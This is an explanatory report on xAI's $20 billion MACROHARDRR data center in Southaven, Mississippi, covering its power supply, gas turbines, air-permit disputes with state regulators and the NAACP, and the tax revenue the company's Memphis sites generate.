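# xAI's $20 billion MACROHARDRR data center in Southaven, Mississippi

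## The company, the sites and the terms

On January 8, 2026, Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves announced that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, would invest more than $20 billion in a data center in Southaven, a city just south of Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had bought an existing building there and was converting it into the data center, called MACROHARDRR. The Mississippi Governor's Office said in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) that operations were expected to begin in February.

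Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that also works inside X, Musk's social media platform. It also sells image and voice tools and products for government agencies. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI, so both names appear in accounts of the project. In Southaven, xAI acts through a subsidiary, MZX Tech, which holds property and applies for the permits.

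Musk calls the building "Macroharder", according to the entry *xAI* in the trade directory Baxtel. The similarly named Macrohard is a software platform that the company is developing. Its aim is "a fully AI-operated software company", according to the *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public.

### The sites and the state line

xAI has property on both sides of the Tennessee-Mississippi border, which runs between Memphis and Southaven, and four of its sites matter most.

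| Site | Address | State | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, Memphis | Tennessee | xAI's first data center, in a former Electrolux appliance factory |
| Tulane Road building | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | Data center of about 1 million square feet, part of Colossus 2 |
| MACROHARDRR | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Mississippi | Data center in a former GXO Logistics warehouse of about 810,000 square feet, part of Colossus 2 |
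| Southaven power plant | 2875 Stanton Road, Southaven | Mississippi | Gas turbines on a former Duke Energy site, generating electricity for Colossus 2 |

The floor areas and former uses of the three data centers come from Cleanview, a firm that collects energy data. Street numbers on Tulane Road vary between lists, and the directory Data Center Map has entries for both 5400 and 5414.

MACROHARDRR is about a third of a mile from the Tulane Road building, by Data Center Map's measurement. The state line runs between them, with MACROHARDRR and the power plant in Mississippi and the Tulane Road building in Tennessee. Colossus 1 is about eight miles from Tulane Road, in an industrial park in Memphis. Gaffney (2026) writes in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*: "The gas burns in Mississippi; the electricity crosses to Tennessee." This is true of the Tulane Road building,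 which is what Gaffney means by Colossus 2, but not of MACROHARDRR, since it is in Mississippi.

The name "Colossus 2" is confusing because sources use it differently. Cleanview and Gaffney use it for the Tulane Road building alone, while SpaceX uses it for all the company's data centers in Memphis and Southaven except Colossus 1. MACROHARDRR was therefore the company's "third" data center when Musk welcomed the governor's announcement in January, but part of the second in the prospectus SpaceX wrote a few months later. The wider meaning is more useful because the buildings are close together and belong to one system. It also matches the practice of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and public records. Epoch AI counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are within roughly ten kilometers of each other.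 Colossus 1 is about 13 kilometers away, so it counts as a separate data center.

Colossus 2 has kept growing on the Mississippi side. Musk wrote in the autumn of 2026 that two more Southaven data centers, Gun Range and Spam, were nearing operation (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Gun Range is on the city's former police and fire training ground. Spam is in a former Hormel building and is named after the Hormel product.

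The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has its own 802-megawatt gas plant in Southaven. It is not part of the project and is different from the Southaven power plant in the table. According to Lockwood's notes on the Colossus machines, the TVA plant is right beside the Tulane Road property.

### Why the chips sit together

A model like Grok consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's answers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, one of xAI's earlier models, took about 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to do the same work, even if it had enough memory.

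Companies get that down to months by dividing the job among many thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do large numbers of calculations at once. Each group of chips works out corrections to the model from its own portion of the data, and the groups have to combine their corrections before the next round, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* explains that all the chips in a training center have to share and synchronize data constantly. An ordinary data center has less of this problem because it may be handling many unrelated tasks, such as web hosting and video streaming. Warehouses roughly 20 miles apart can still work as one cluster, but shorter distances help. A third of a mile is well within that range, and SpaceX describes the Colossus 2 buildings as parts of one "coherent" training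 cluster, meaning that their machines can work on the same job.

The same need for fast connections means that GPUs are packed closely together inside each building. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI. Racks in data centers without AI work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so every AI data center needs a lot of cooling equipment outdoors. Independent estimates are possible because analysts can count the chillers in satellite photographs.

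Electricity therefore limits how many chips can run. SpaceX told investors that the availability of power and of "powered shells", meaning buildings ready to supply electricity to computers, determines how quickly it can add computing capacity. Cleanview puts the wait for a new grid connection at more than five years in some American markets. Gaffney reported that the Memphis-area grid could not deliver enough power on the company's schedule, so the company put gas turbines next to where the power is used. Epoch AI guesses in *Colossus 2* (2026) that the company may have chosen Mississippi because the state might approve the turbines faster.

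### What a gigawatt measures

A watt is a rate of using or producing energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, roughly the demand of a million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Two data centers of equal wattage may differ a lot in how much they can compute, because a newer chip can do more calculations with the same electricity. The industry still quotes gigawatts because power is the scarce resource.

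A gigawatt figure can refer to a data center's IT power, its total demand or the generating capacity of the power plant that supplies it. IT power is the electricity that the servers, which contain the chips, can draw, along with the switches and other equipment that connect them. Total demand also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Generating capacity is the most electricity that the power plant's turbines can produce at one moment.

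The first group of computers at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI dates to October 2025, makes a convenient example. SpaceX's prospectus gives it about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that phrase to mean the power of the servers alone, partly because the reading agrees with the cooling equipment visible from above. The remaining steps are multiplication, with ratios that Epoch AI derived from equipment specifications and industry surveys:

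- Servers: 210 MW.
- IT power: 210 × 1.14, or about 239 MW.
- Total demand at full load: 239 × 1.4, or about 335 MW.

The second ratio is less certain because cooling systems differ considerably in efficiency. Epoch AI elsewhere says that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to IT power, which would put total demand between 287 and 359 MW. These figures are all for peak demand. At a typical site, idle time and maintenance reduce average consumption over a year to between 60 and 80% of capacity, or about 200 to 270 MW here.

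The 335 MW comes to roughly 3 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, another 100 MW would let the company run about 33,000 more processors, which largely explains why it has pursued turbines so hard.

A plant that serves a 335 MW load without the grid needs more than 335 MW of turbines, because some will be out of service at any given time. It needs fewer if the grid or batteries supply part of the load. Gaffney reported that the Southaven power plant had about 1,775 MW of generating capacity by July 2026. This is the combined output the turbines could produce, so it doesn't directly show how much power the data centers use.

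The public statements of January 2026 did not make these distinctions. The Governor's Office wrote that MACROHARDRR would raise xAI's "computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts". Musk spoke of "training compute" of about 2 GW. According to the Associated Press, Anthony Armstrong, xAI's chief financial officer, said at the same event that the cluster would hold the world's largest supercomputer, with 2 gigawatts of computing power. All three were describing the company's data centers together. MACROHARDRR accounts for only part of the 2 GW, and none of the three said how much.

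No one specified whether the 2 GW referred to server power, IT power or the facility's total demand. By Epoch AI's ratios, 2 GW of server power implies a total demand of about 3.2 GW, and 2 GW of IT power implies 2.8 GW. If 2 GW is already the total, the computers get about 1.4 GW of it. SpaceX's prospectus does not settle the matter, because its definition of "gigawatt-scale" covers facilities that "generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more. However, it also states that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 GW of "compute power". It seems most likely that Musk was using the same measure in January, though this is an inference. If so, the 2 GW referred to servers, and total demand would be about 3.2 GW.

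### Turbines, permits and the state agencies

A gas turbine draws in air, compresses it, mixes it with fuel and burns the mixture at more than 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The hot gas expands through rows of blades, turning a shaft that drives both the compressor and an electrical generator, according to the Department of Energy's *How Gas Turbine Power Plants Work*. A turbine without a second stage to recover heat from the exhaust turns only about 20 to 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

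Burning fuel that hot also produces nitrogen oxides, which the EPA's *Basic Information about NO2* describes as a group of highly reactive gases. The best known is nitrogen dioxide, which has a national limit in outdoor air. According to the American Lung Association's *What Is Nitrogen Dioxide?*, nitrogen oxides also help form ozone and fine particles.

An air permit is permission to build or operate a source of such pollution. It limits what the source may emit and usually specifies the pollution controls, the monitoring and the records the operator must keep. According to Epoch AI, facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements under Title V of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. But Mississippi took the position that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit, and the company started with turbines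 on trailers. These are the "temporary" turbines. The "permanent" turbines, which the state has authorized for the same site, have a permit.

Two state bodies share decisions about air quality. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) is the regulator, and the Permit Board formally issues, modifies, denies or revokes permits under the Clean Air Act and several other laws, according to MDEQ's *Permit Board*. Seven of the Board's nine members serve because of a state office they hold, and most of those send a deputy. The governor appoints the other two; one must be a retired professional engineer and the other a retired water well contractor. The Board normally meets once a month.

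People who object to a permit can bring their case to the same Board, which holds formal evidentiary hearings, or has a hearing officer conduct them, under the Mississippi Administrative Code. The Board shares its executive director with the regulator, MDEQ, whose employees also serve as the Board's staff, according to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (2021). To limit conflicts of interest, state rules provide for replacing members where necessary so that a majority draws no significant income from businesses subject to air permits, but they don't change the Board's reliance on MDEQ's director and staff.

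The Mississippi Development Authority (MDA), the state's economic development agency, approved xAI for a data center incentive that exempts certified companies from sales and use tax on computing equipment and software.

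## 2024 to mid-2025: xAI builds its first Memphis data centers

### The factory on Paul R. Lowry Road

xAI leased the former Electrolux plant in Memphis and began converting it in the spring of 2024. A new road on the site marks the start of construction, on April 24, in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The company put its computers in four halls of 25,000 GPUs each, according to Lockwood. On September 2 Musk announced that the full cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors had come online over the weekend. He wrote that the work had taken 122 days, as Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reported the next day.

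The 122-day figure is fairly well supported. Counting back from September 2 gives May 3, nine days after Epoch AI's starting date. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* repeats the figure and adds that others had told the company the work would take 24 months. NVIDIA (2024) also gave 122 days, and said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. But Nvidia supplied the chips and helped build the site, so its account is hardly independent. Hetzner wrote that xAI chose Memphis only in June, which conflicts with construction in the spring. The public probably found out in June.

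Sources disagree about the first expansion. Musk said in September 2024 that the cluster would double to 200,000 processors within a few months, including 50,000 of the newer H200 model. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, 2025, and counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, but xAI describes all 200,000 as H100s on its page. The company also says that the doubling took 92 days and the whole project took 276. Subtracting the 122 days before the opening leaves 154, so the 92 days must exclude about two months after the opening.

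In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 later-generation B200 processors. Epoch AI estimates that IT power rose from 139 MW at the opening to 278 MW in February and 340 MW in July. SpaceXAI has since rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, another AI company.

### Finding the electricity

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's public utility, distributes electricity that it buys from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The old factory had 8 MW available, as Local Memphis reported in 2024, but xAI wanted 150 MW. MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council that the utility would raise a nearby substation's capacity to 50 MW by August 1, 2024, at a cost of $760,000, according to WREG.

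The other 100 MW required a new substation beside the data center and $1.7 million of work on a transmission line, according to an MLGW fact sheet. xAI also had to join a demand response program, in which customers use less power when the grid is short of it. TVA's board had to agree as well, because the threshold for its approval is 100 MW, according to West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer*.

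The Memphis coalition (2024), a group of environmental organizations, asked TVA to refuse the request. It argued that TVA's own statements raised doubts about reliability, that federal law required an environmental review first, and that MLGW had skipped approvals from its board and the city council. Sink (2024), MLGW's general counsel, replied that MLGW did not need those approvals and could not legally refuse service it was able to provide. MLGW's engineering studies had found that the upgrades would protect other customers. Even so, Sink urged TVA to make demand response a condition, citing the "enormity of the request".

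TVA's board approved the 150 MW on November 7, 2024. TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said that the utility had an obligation to serve but could set conditions, according to WKMS's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). xAI committed to install Megapacks, large batteries made by Tesla, and to be able to reduce its power use at 30 minutes' notice.

The new substation was still unfinished in January 2025, and MLGW was reviewing a request for another 150 MW, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI's utility bills suggest that it fully connected to the substation in April, according to The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026). The bills came to more than $50 million for the year. In May, MLGW (2025) confirmed that the site was receiving 150 MW and said it expected to deliver the second 150 MW in the fall. Cleanview concludes from satellite images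 that the second new substation is now complete, for a total of 300 MW.

For its first seven months, Colossus 1 had roughly 50 MW from the grid, far less than its computers needed. Gas turbines on trailers supplied most of the rest. In August 2024, opponents counted at least 18 turbines: four of 16 MW and 14 that reportedly produced 2.5 MW each, for a total of 99 MW. Adding the grid supply gives about 149 MW, almost exactly the peak demand that MLGW had planned for. By Epoch AI's ratios, however, 139 MW of IT power would require about 195 MW with cooling and losses. Either the cooling used less power than those ratios assume, more turbines had started by September, or the 100,000 processors could not all run at full load on the opening weekend.

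The batteries store electricity that can keep a site running during an outage or a peak in demand on the grid. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* reported 150 MW of batteries in 2025. Cleanview later counted 119 Megapacks, with a capacity of about 120 MW.

Mayor Paul Young said that xAI was building its substations at its own expense, but WREG reported that xAI would recover about $24 million for the first one through a monthly "margin allowance". Sink said that revenue from xAI's electricity use would offset the cost of MLGW's part of the substation, as with other customers who need an expansion.

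### The dispute over the Memphis turbines

xAI started the turbines without applying for an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues such permits in Memphis, took the view that temporary turbines did not need one, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. Officials relied on an exemption that they said allowed up to 364 days of operation.

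Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024), in *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, disputed this in a letter to the department. They wrote for local environmental groups, with lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit legal organization. In their view the 364 days came from a federal exemption for "nonroad engines", and the turbines did not qualify:

1. The Clean Air Act's definition of a nonroad engine leaves out any engine that is subject to the federal performance standards for new sources of pollution.
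2. Those standards cover turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour.
3. Each of the four larger turbines could burn about 155 million Btu an hour. The smaller ones, if press reports had the model right, could burn about 25 million.
4. Trailers make no difference, because the standards treat a turbine as stationary unless it propels itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle.

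This argument was strong for the four larger machines, because their model was visible from outside the property and their fuel use was more than 15 times the threshold. It was weaker for the other 14, because nobody outside the company had confirmed what they were.

The groups were concerned about smog. Ozone in the Memphis area had exceeded the national standard for three years in a row, and they calculated that the 18 turbines could emit about 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would have made the site the ninth-largest source in the county.

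The number of turbines was also disputed. In April 2025 SELC released thermal images, which distinguish running turbines from idle ones by their heat. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* says that the images showed more than 30 in operation. SELC counted 35 on the site in total. In a June 2025 City of Memphis newsletter, Young denied that xAI was running 35 turbines illegally and said that it was running 21 mobile units legally. xAI's permit application covered only 15. When the county ruled on the application in July, imaging showed 24 on the site, according to Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*.

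These counts may conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different months and a turbine on the site is not necessarily running. The images are good evidence that more than 30 turbines ran in the spring. A lower count in June does not refute that or settle whether the turbines were legal.

Young argued that the turbines would supply power until the substations for grid power were ready, and would then serve only as emergency backup. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the area's business association, also described the 15 turbines in the application as backup, but it called them permanent, while Young called them "temporary-use".

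On June 17, 2025, the NAACP gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the Clean Air Act requires before a lawsuit. According to Fortune (2025), SELC's Patrick Anderson said that there was no exemption for turbines and that, in any case, more than 364 days had passed. xAI responded that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously.

The county granted the permit on July 2. It covers 15 turbines and expires on January 2, 2027. The health department said that xAI had met all applicable requirements and that the turbines would have selective catalytic reduction, according to the Tri-State Defender. This equipment uses a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Before the county granted the permit, none of the turbines had pollution controls for smog-forming emissions, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*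 (Wittenberg, 2025).

The opponents had won controls on 15 turbines, but the county had not accepted their reading of the law. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) objected that the decision ignored the turbines outside the permit. Two weeks later the center appealed to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board on behalf of the NAACP (2025) and Young, Gifted & Green, a local environmental group. The appeal challenged the permit and the county's handling of the unpermitted turbines. xAI removed many of the turbines as grid power arrived, and Cleanview counted 12 in May 2026.

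### What Memphis receives in tax

Young said Memphis gave the project no tax incentives. He projected that it would pay $12 million in property tax to the city and $14 million to the county in its first year, and he proposed reserving a quarter of the city's share for the neighborhoods around the site. The council approved the proposal 11 to 0 on August 19, 2025 (Dries, 2025, *City Council votes on xAI tax revenue, MATA money, Oak Court OK*).

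The Memphis City Council's *Ordinance No. 5953* allocates an amount equal to 25% of the property tax the city collects on AI buildings and equipment to public purposes within five miles. But the council must appropriate the money each year, and the amount falls if other public bodies set aside funds for the same areas.

The first year's allocation was $3,259,282. If the city made no such deduction, it collected about $13.0 million, slightly more than Young had projected. That total matches the estimate of around $13 million that MLK50 (2025) reported from the city. Young said that the fund could exceed $100 million over a decade as the project grew, but at the first year's rate that would take about 31 years. To reach $100 million within a decade, the tax base would have to grow a great deal, and the Tulane Road building is included in the calculation only from the 2027 fiscal year.

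Residents and officials disagreed about how to spend the money. The city's July 2026 plan put $1.4 million into home repairs and $500,000 into paid cleanup work, according to the Memphis Flyer's *City To Invest $3.2 Million Into 38109 Community* (2026). Councilwoman Jerri Green objected that it had nothing specifically for residents' health. Renee Sekander, the mayor's deputy chief of staff, replied that home repairs help people with asthma by improving indoor air. The Daily Memphian's *Southwest Memphis residents balk at city officials' $3.2 million SpaceXAI tax fund* reported that a town hall meeting in September ended abruptly after residents rejected the plan and demanded spending on health care.

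In November 2026, the city went ahead with the same $3.26 million budget, split across nine programs. Hackett (2026) reported in *City Uses Data Center Tax Revenue to Assist Memphians with Home Repair* that the first program offers eligible residents interest-free, forgivable loans of up to $25,000 for home repairs. Its share of the budget had grown to $2 million by then, Haslam (2026) reported in *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*. The other eight programs had not yet started. They include air quality monitoring and free air purifiers, which are closer to what residents had asked for but are not health care.

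### Tulane Road and the state line

xAI was already planning a larger site while the dispute went on. It bought property around 5400 Tulane Road in March 2025, according to Lockwood, including a building that dates from 2023. Epoch AI has land clearing next to the building from February 28, so work may have begun shortly before the sale closed.

The location looked promising for grid power. MLGW noted in May that a very large substation was just west of the building and TVA's gas plant was just across the border. Hardiman (2025) reported in *XAI's second data center* that the utility had discussed supplying up to 1.1 GW, enough for 40% of Memphis, but could not deliver it soon and was not formally studying it. xAI had not submitted a final request. On July 22, MLGW (2025) stated that it was supplying the address with about half a megawatt through the building's existing connection. Three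 months later, the first group of computers there had about 239 MW of IT power.

The company again needed its own power plant, and this time it could put one across the state line in Mississippi. The former Duke Energy site in Southaven is about a mile south of the Tulane Road building and still had high-voltage transmission lines. Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, wrote on August 1 that the Tulane Road purchase had made property in the city's industrial zone "ideal for further expansion", according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025).

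Turbines in Southaven would need air permits from Mississippi's regulator, MDEQ, rather than from Shelby County. Both authorities let portable turbines run for about a year without a permit, so Mississippi's rule was not obviously looser. But the year in Memphis had run out, and the NAACP was threatening to sue. In Southaven, xAI could start a new year under a different regulator and still be close enough to send the electricity back to Tennessee.

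## Mid-2025 to December 2025: the Southaven power plant site and its first turbines

### The former Duke Energy site

xAI was preparing to enter Mississippi two months before it bought land there. MZX Tech applied to register in the state on May 16, 2025, according to a filing that the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) cites. In mid-July the subsidiary bought 114.49 acres at 2875 Stanton Road from a local property investment company. Bakken (2025), in *xAI buys Southaven property*, found the sale in public records, along with an easement dated July 16 that lets the buyer build transmission lines.

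The deed gives the price as $10, but SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, explained that this is only a placeholder. Bisnow's *Elon Musk's xAI Acquires Power Plant Site Near AI Data Centers* reported the $10 figure, while CoStar News' *Supercomputer project led by Musk expands Memphis property holdings* (2025) reported $10 million. The higher figure is far more believable, but Mississippi does not make sale prices public, so the land records can't confirm it.

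Duke Energy had developed a 640 MW gas plant on the site. It was due to open in the summer of 2002, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Duke/Fluor Daniel to build four natural gas-fired power plants* (2002), but Bisnow dates the plant to 2003. Duke sold it to KGen Partners in 2004 as part of a $475 million deal for eight power plants, according to Electricity Forum's *Duke Energy Sells 8 Power Plants in $475 Million Deal*. SuperTalk mistakenly gives that sum as the price of the Southaven site alone. The plant changed hands again, and its operating permit for air emissions ended in November 2010, according to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's online site record, *MZX Tech LLC*. xAI therefore acquired a site with useful power lines but no current permission to burn gas.

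Local reports put the site 1 to 1.5 miles from the Tulane Road building. Bisnow's figure of six miles is wrong, because a satellite photograph in the NAACP's notice shows both properties in one frame. Mississippi Today's *Southaven residents fear pollution, complain of noise* describes houses in the Colonial Hills subdivision half a mile from the turbines. An elementary school is about a mile away, according to Earthjustice, a legal nonprofit that represents the NAACP.

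Some turbines seem to have reached Southaven before the sale. 512 Pixels' *xAI May Turn to North Mississippi for Powering Second Memphis Site* quotes a Daily Memphian report that a handful were behind trees in a self-storage company's parking lot. They were the same brand as those at Colossus 1 and did not appear to be running. On August 1, Mayor Musselwhite wrote that the Duke site would likely supply the Tulane Road building, The Daily Memphian reported.

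### The turbines arrive

MZX Tech brought the first three turbines to the site on the same day, August 1. MDEQ had told xAI three days earlier that they did not need an air permit. The best record of what followed is the inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement that MDEQ and MZX Tech signed the next summer, when the site had 69 turbines. The first 27 arrived as follows:

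| Date | Turbines added | Total on site |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 smaller | 3 |
| August 18–29, 2025 | 4 smaller, 11 larger | 18 |
| November 30–December 7, 2025 | 6 smaller | 24 |
| December 18, 2025 | 2 larger | 26 |
| January 6, 2026 | 1 smaller | 27 |

The smaller machines are Solar Turbines SMT-130s, rated at about 16.5 MW each. Nearly all the larger ones are GE Vernova TM2500s, rated at 25 or 30 MW. Some may have come from Memphis. Mississippi Today cites a Wall Street Journal report that xAI moved turbines from there to Mississippi.

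xAI's first email to MDEQ described the turbines only as portable and gas-fired, and gave no number, model or emissions estimate. When the department asked for details, xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants, reported in August that the company planned to have 16 turbines, and on September 6 that it planned to have 17. On September 10, the consultant reported that an eighteenth was coming. According to the inventory, however, all 18 had been on the site since August 29, before either September report.

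The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit that April, alleges that xAI and MZX Tech installed 27 turbines and began operating them between August and December 2025. The inventory lists 26 at the end of December and dates the 27th turbine to January 6, but an aerial photograph from January 3 already shows 27. The complaint is therefore about right on the number of machines.

It is less certain that all 27 were running. The consultant told MDEQ on December 11 that the first 18 were operational and that the next nine would not start until they had their pollution controls. According to the complaint itself, the controls on the newer SMT-130s were still incomplete on January 8. Unless the company broke that commitment, some of the nine had not started by the end of the year.

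Mississippi Today reported in November that xAI had placed 59 turbines in Southaven. That count combines the 18 temporary turbines with 41 permanent ones that were still waiting for a permit.

### Capacity and pollution controls

The consultant first gave the 18 turbines a combined generating capacity of 400.5 MW and later used lower figures that total 354 MW. The totals differ mostly because the first uses the manufacturers' ratings and the second uses the output the company expected in Southaven. An SMT-130, for instance, counts as 16.5 MW in the first total and 13 MW in the second. The NAACP uses the lower figures to calculate a capacity of at least 495 MW for all 27 turbines, while the ratings in the inventory total about 576 MW.

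Even 354 MW was only slightly more than the first group of computers at the Tulane Road building needed, which by Epoch AI's ratios was about 335 MW at full load, including cooling and losses. If one of the larger turbines had stopped, the rest could not have met that demand without power from batteries or the grid.

The computers were probably not at full load at first. Thermal imaging from an aircraft on October 31 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running (five SMT-130s and four TM2500s). At the outputs the company expected, those nine could produce roughly 150 to 175 MW. The imaging captured only one moment and may have missed some running turbines, but it is consistent with a data center that was still starting up.

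The two models also limit nitrogen oxides differently. The SMT-130s have selective catalytic reduction, the exhaust treatment that xAI had agreed to use on its 15 permitted turbines in Memphis. They also have a second catalyst for carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. The TM2500s inject purified water into the flame, which cools it so that less nitrogen oxide forms. According to the consultant, the TM2500s' exhaust contains about 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, compared with 2 parts per million for the SMT-130s.

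Only seven of the first 18 turbines were SMT-130s, the smaller model, and they made up about a quarter of the 354 MW. The other 11 turbines, which made up the remaining three quarters, had the weaker control. No emissions monitoring was in place to confirm either emissions figure.

xAI obtained turbines from Solaris, a Houston company that rents out mobile generating equipment, and the two formed a joint venture called Stateline. The partner's share is 49.9%, according to the results that Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2026) published in February, which leaves Solaris with a narrow majority. This is a share of the venture as a whole and doesn't show how many of the Southaven turbines it owns. The NAACP's notice treats MZX Tech and xAI as the owners or operators of the plant.

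### How the power reaches the computers

Gas arrives through supply lines, and each turbine drives a generator. The NAACP's complaint lists at least ten transformers between the rows of turbines. Transformers raise the voltage, which reduces the energy lost along the power lines. The complaint also identifies two white buildings as probable switch houses, where operators can connect and disconnect circuits. From there, power lines run north across the state line to the Tulane Road building.

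Tesla Megapacks stand beside that building. xAI announced in November 2025 that more were arriving, and Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) puts their value at $375 million. By January there were hundreds, according to a Daily Memphian article quoted in a League of Women Voters newsletter (2026).

At Colossus 1, xAI had agreed to use batteries partly to relieve the grid. At Colossus 2, batteries also protect the turbines from sudden changes in the computers' power demand. During training, the chips all calculate and then all pause to exchange results, so the whole building's power demand rises and falls with them. Tesla's *Megapack at Data Centers* (2025), a presentation for the Texas grid operator, describes slow swings that take between one and ten seconds and fast ones that repeat 5 to 30 times a second. Demand can fall to 10% of its peak.

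The first computers at Colossus 2 have about 239 MW of IT power, so a drop of that size would be around 215 MW, or about 60% of the expected output of the first 18 turbines. A turbine can't follow such changes because it is a heavy spinning machine whose fuel supply takes time to adjust. Tesla warns that generators without a grid connection may oscillate beyond their specifications.

The batteries charge during each pause and discharge when the chips resume, so the turbines have a steadier load. Tesla says they reduce the variability by more than 70%, though it has an obvious interest in the number. It costs less up front to make the chips do useless calculations during the pauses. Engineers training Meta's Llama models did this, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*, but at a gigawatt the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

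### MDEQ's exemption

xAI met with MDEQ in the summer of 2025 about a permanent 1.2 GW power plant on the site. It accepted that it would need a permit before building that plant. In an email on July 25, Brent Mayo, the company's vice president of operations, wrote that it also planned to bring in temporary turbines for use until the permit arrived, and that this was "allowed".

Jaricus Whitlock, the head of MDEQ's Air Division, agreed on July 29, two working days later. The one-page letter, Whitlock (2025), in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, rests the exemption on two conditions:

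- The turbines would be "mobile", because "each will remain affixed to a portable unit", such as a flatbed trailer.
- They would be "temporary", because the company intended each one to stay on the site for less than 12 months.

As long as both remained true, Whitlock wrote, the turbines were "exempt from permitting requirements" under Rule 2.13.D of the state's air regulations. The letter also "implores" xAI to keep down nitrogen oxides and fine particles, given the existing air quality in DeSoto County. It suggested but did not require extra pollution controls, and asked the company to report any it used.

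The 12-month limit applied to each turbine separately. A turbine that arrived on December 18, 2025 could stay until December 17, 2026, more than 16 months after the first ones arrived. If the company kept replacing turbines, nothing in the letter would stop the site from operating without a permit for much longer.

Rule 2.13.D lists 15 kinds of equipment that need no permit to build or operate, including recreational heaters, equipment for preparing food for retail sale, and "mobile sources". The NAACP points out that the rule contains no exemption for temporary use and that the state's air plan does not define "mobile sources".

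The time limit probably comes from the federal exemption for "nonroad engines", which was also at issue in Memphis. The Clean Air Act does not count these engines as stationary sources of pollution, the category that includes power plants. A portable engine can qualify as nonroad if it stays in one place for no more than 12 months. Whitlock's letter cites only the state rule, but its conditions closely match the federal definition, and MDEQ told Mississippi Today that it had adopted standards used by the EPA.

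This kind of exemption makes sense for a generator or compressor that a contractor tows from job to job, because the owner would otherwise need a new permit at every stop. Federal regulations on mobile sources generally cover cars, trucks, trains, aircraft and construction equipment, which have their own emission rules and so are still regulated without a factory's permit. In Southaven, by contrast, the exemption meant that regulators were not monitoring the turbines' emissions at all, Mississippi Today reported.

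### Whether a power station on trailers is mobile

MDEQ's case depends on the turbines being mobile. Each one sits on a trailer and can be towed away. The state rule exempts mobile sources and doesn't limit their size or say whether they must move while operating. The EPA had approved the state plan that contains the rule. MDEQ also had some reason to trust the company, which had promised to leave within a year and was applying for a permit for its permanent plant. "I think they have the right intentions," MDEQ's director, Chris Wells, told Mississippi Today.

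Lawyers for the NAACP argued, as they had in Memphis, that federal performance standards cover turbines of this size even on a vehicle, and that an engine subject to those standards can't be a nonroad engine. All 27 turbines exceed the size threshold. Mississippi's own regulations also set permit standards for "temporary" sources, so the lawyers argued that being temporary is not in itself a reason to go without a permit.

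According to the complaint, the company laid concrete pads under the turbines and connected them to gas, water and electrical lines. The exhaust stacks on the SMT-130s are about three stories tall. Concrete costs more than gravel or timber mats and lasts longer, so the NAACP infers that the company planned to use the site for a long time. That inference is sound but adds little, because xAI had openly said it wanted a permanent plant there. It matters more whether the individual turbines could still be moved, and a concrete pad under a trailer does not prevent that.

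The opponents have the better argument on the federal definition of a nonroad engine. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center acknowledged in November 2025 that the EPA had not addressed the question directly. In January 2026, the EPA wrote in the explanation published with its new turbine rule, which the NAACP's notice quotes, that turbines covered by the performance standards, "including portable turbines", are not nonroad engines.

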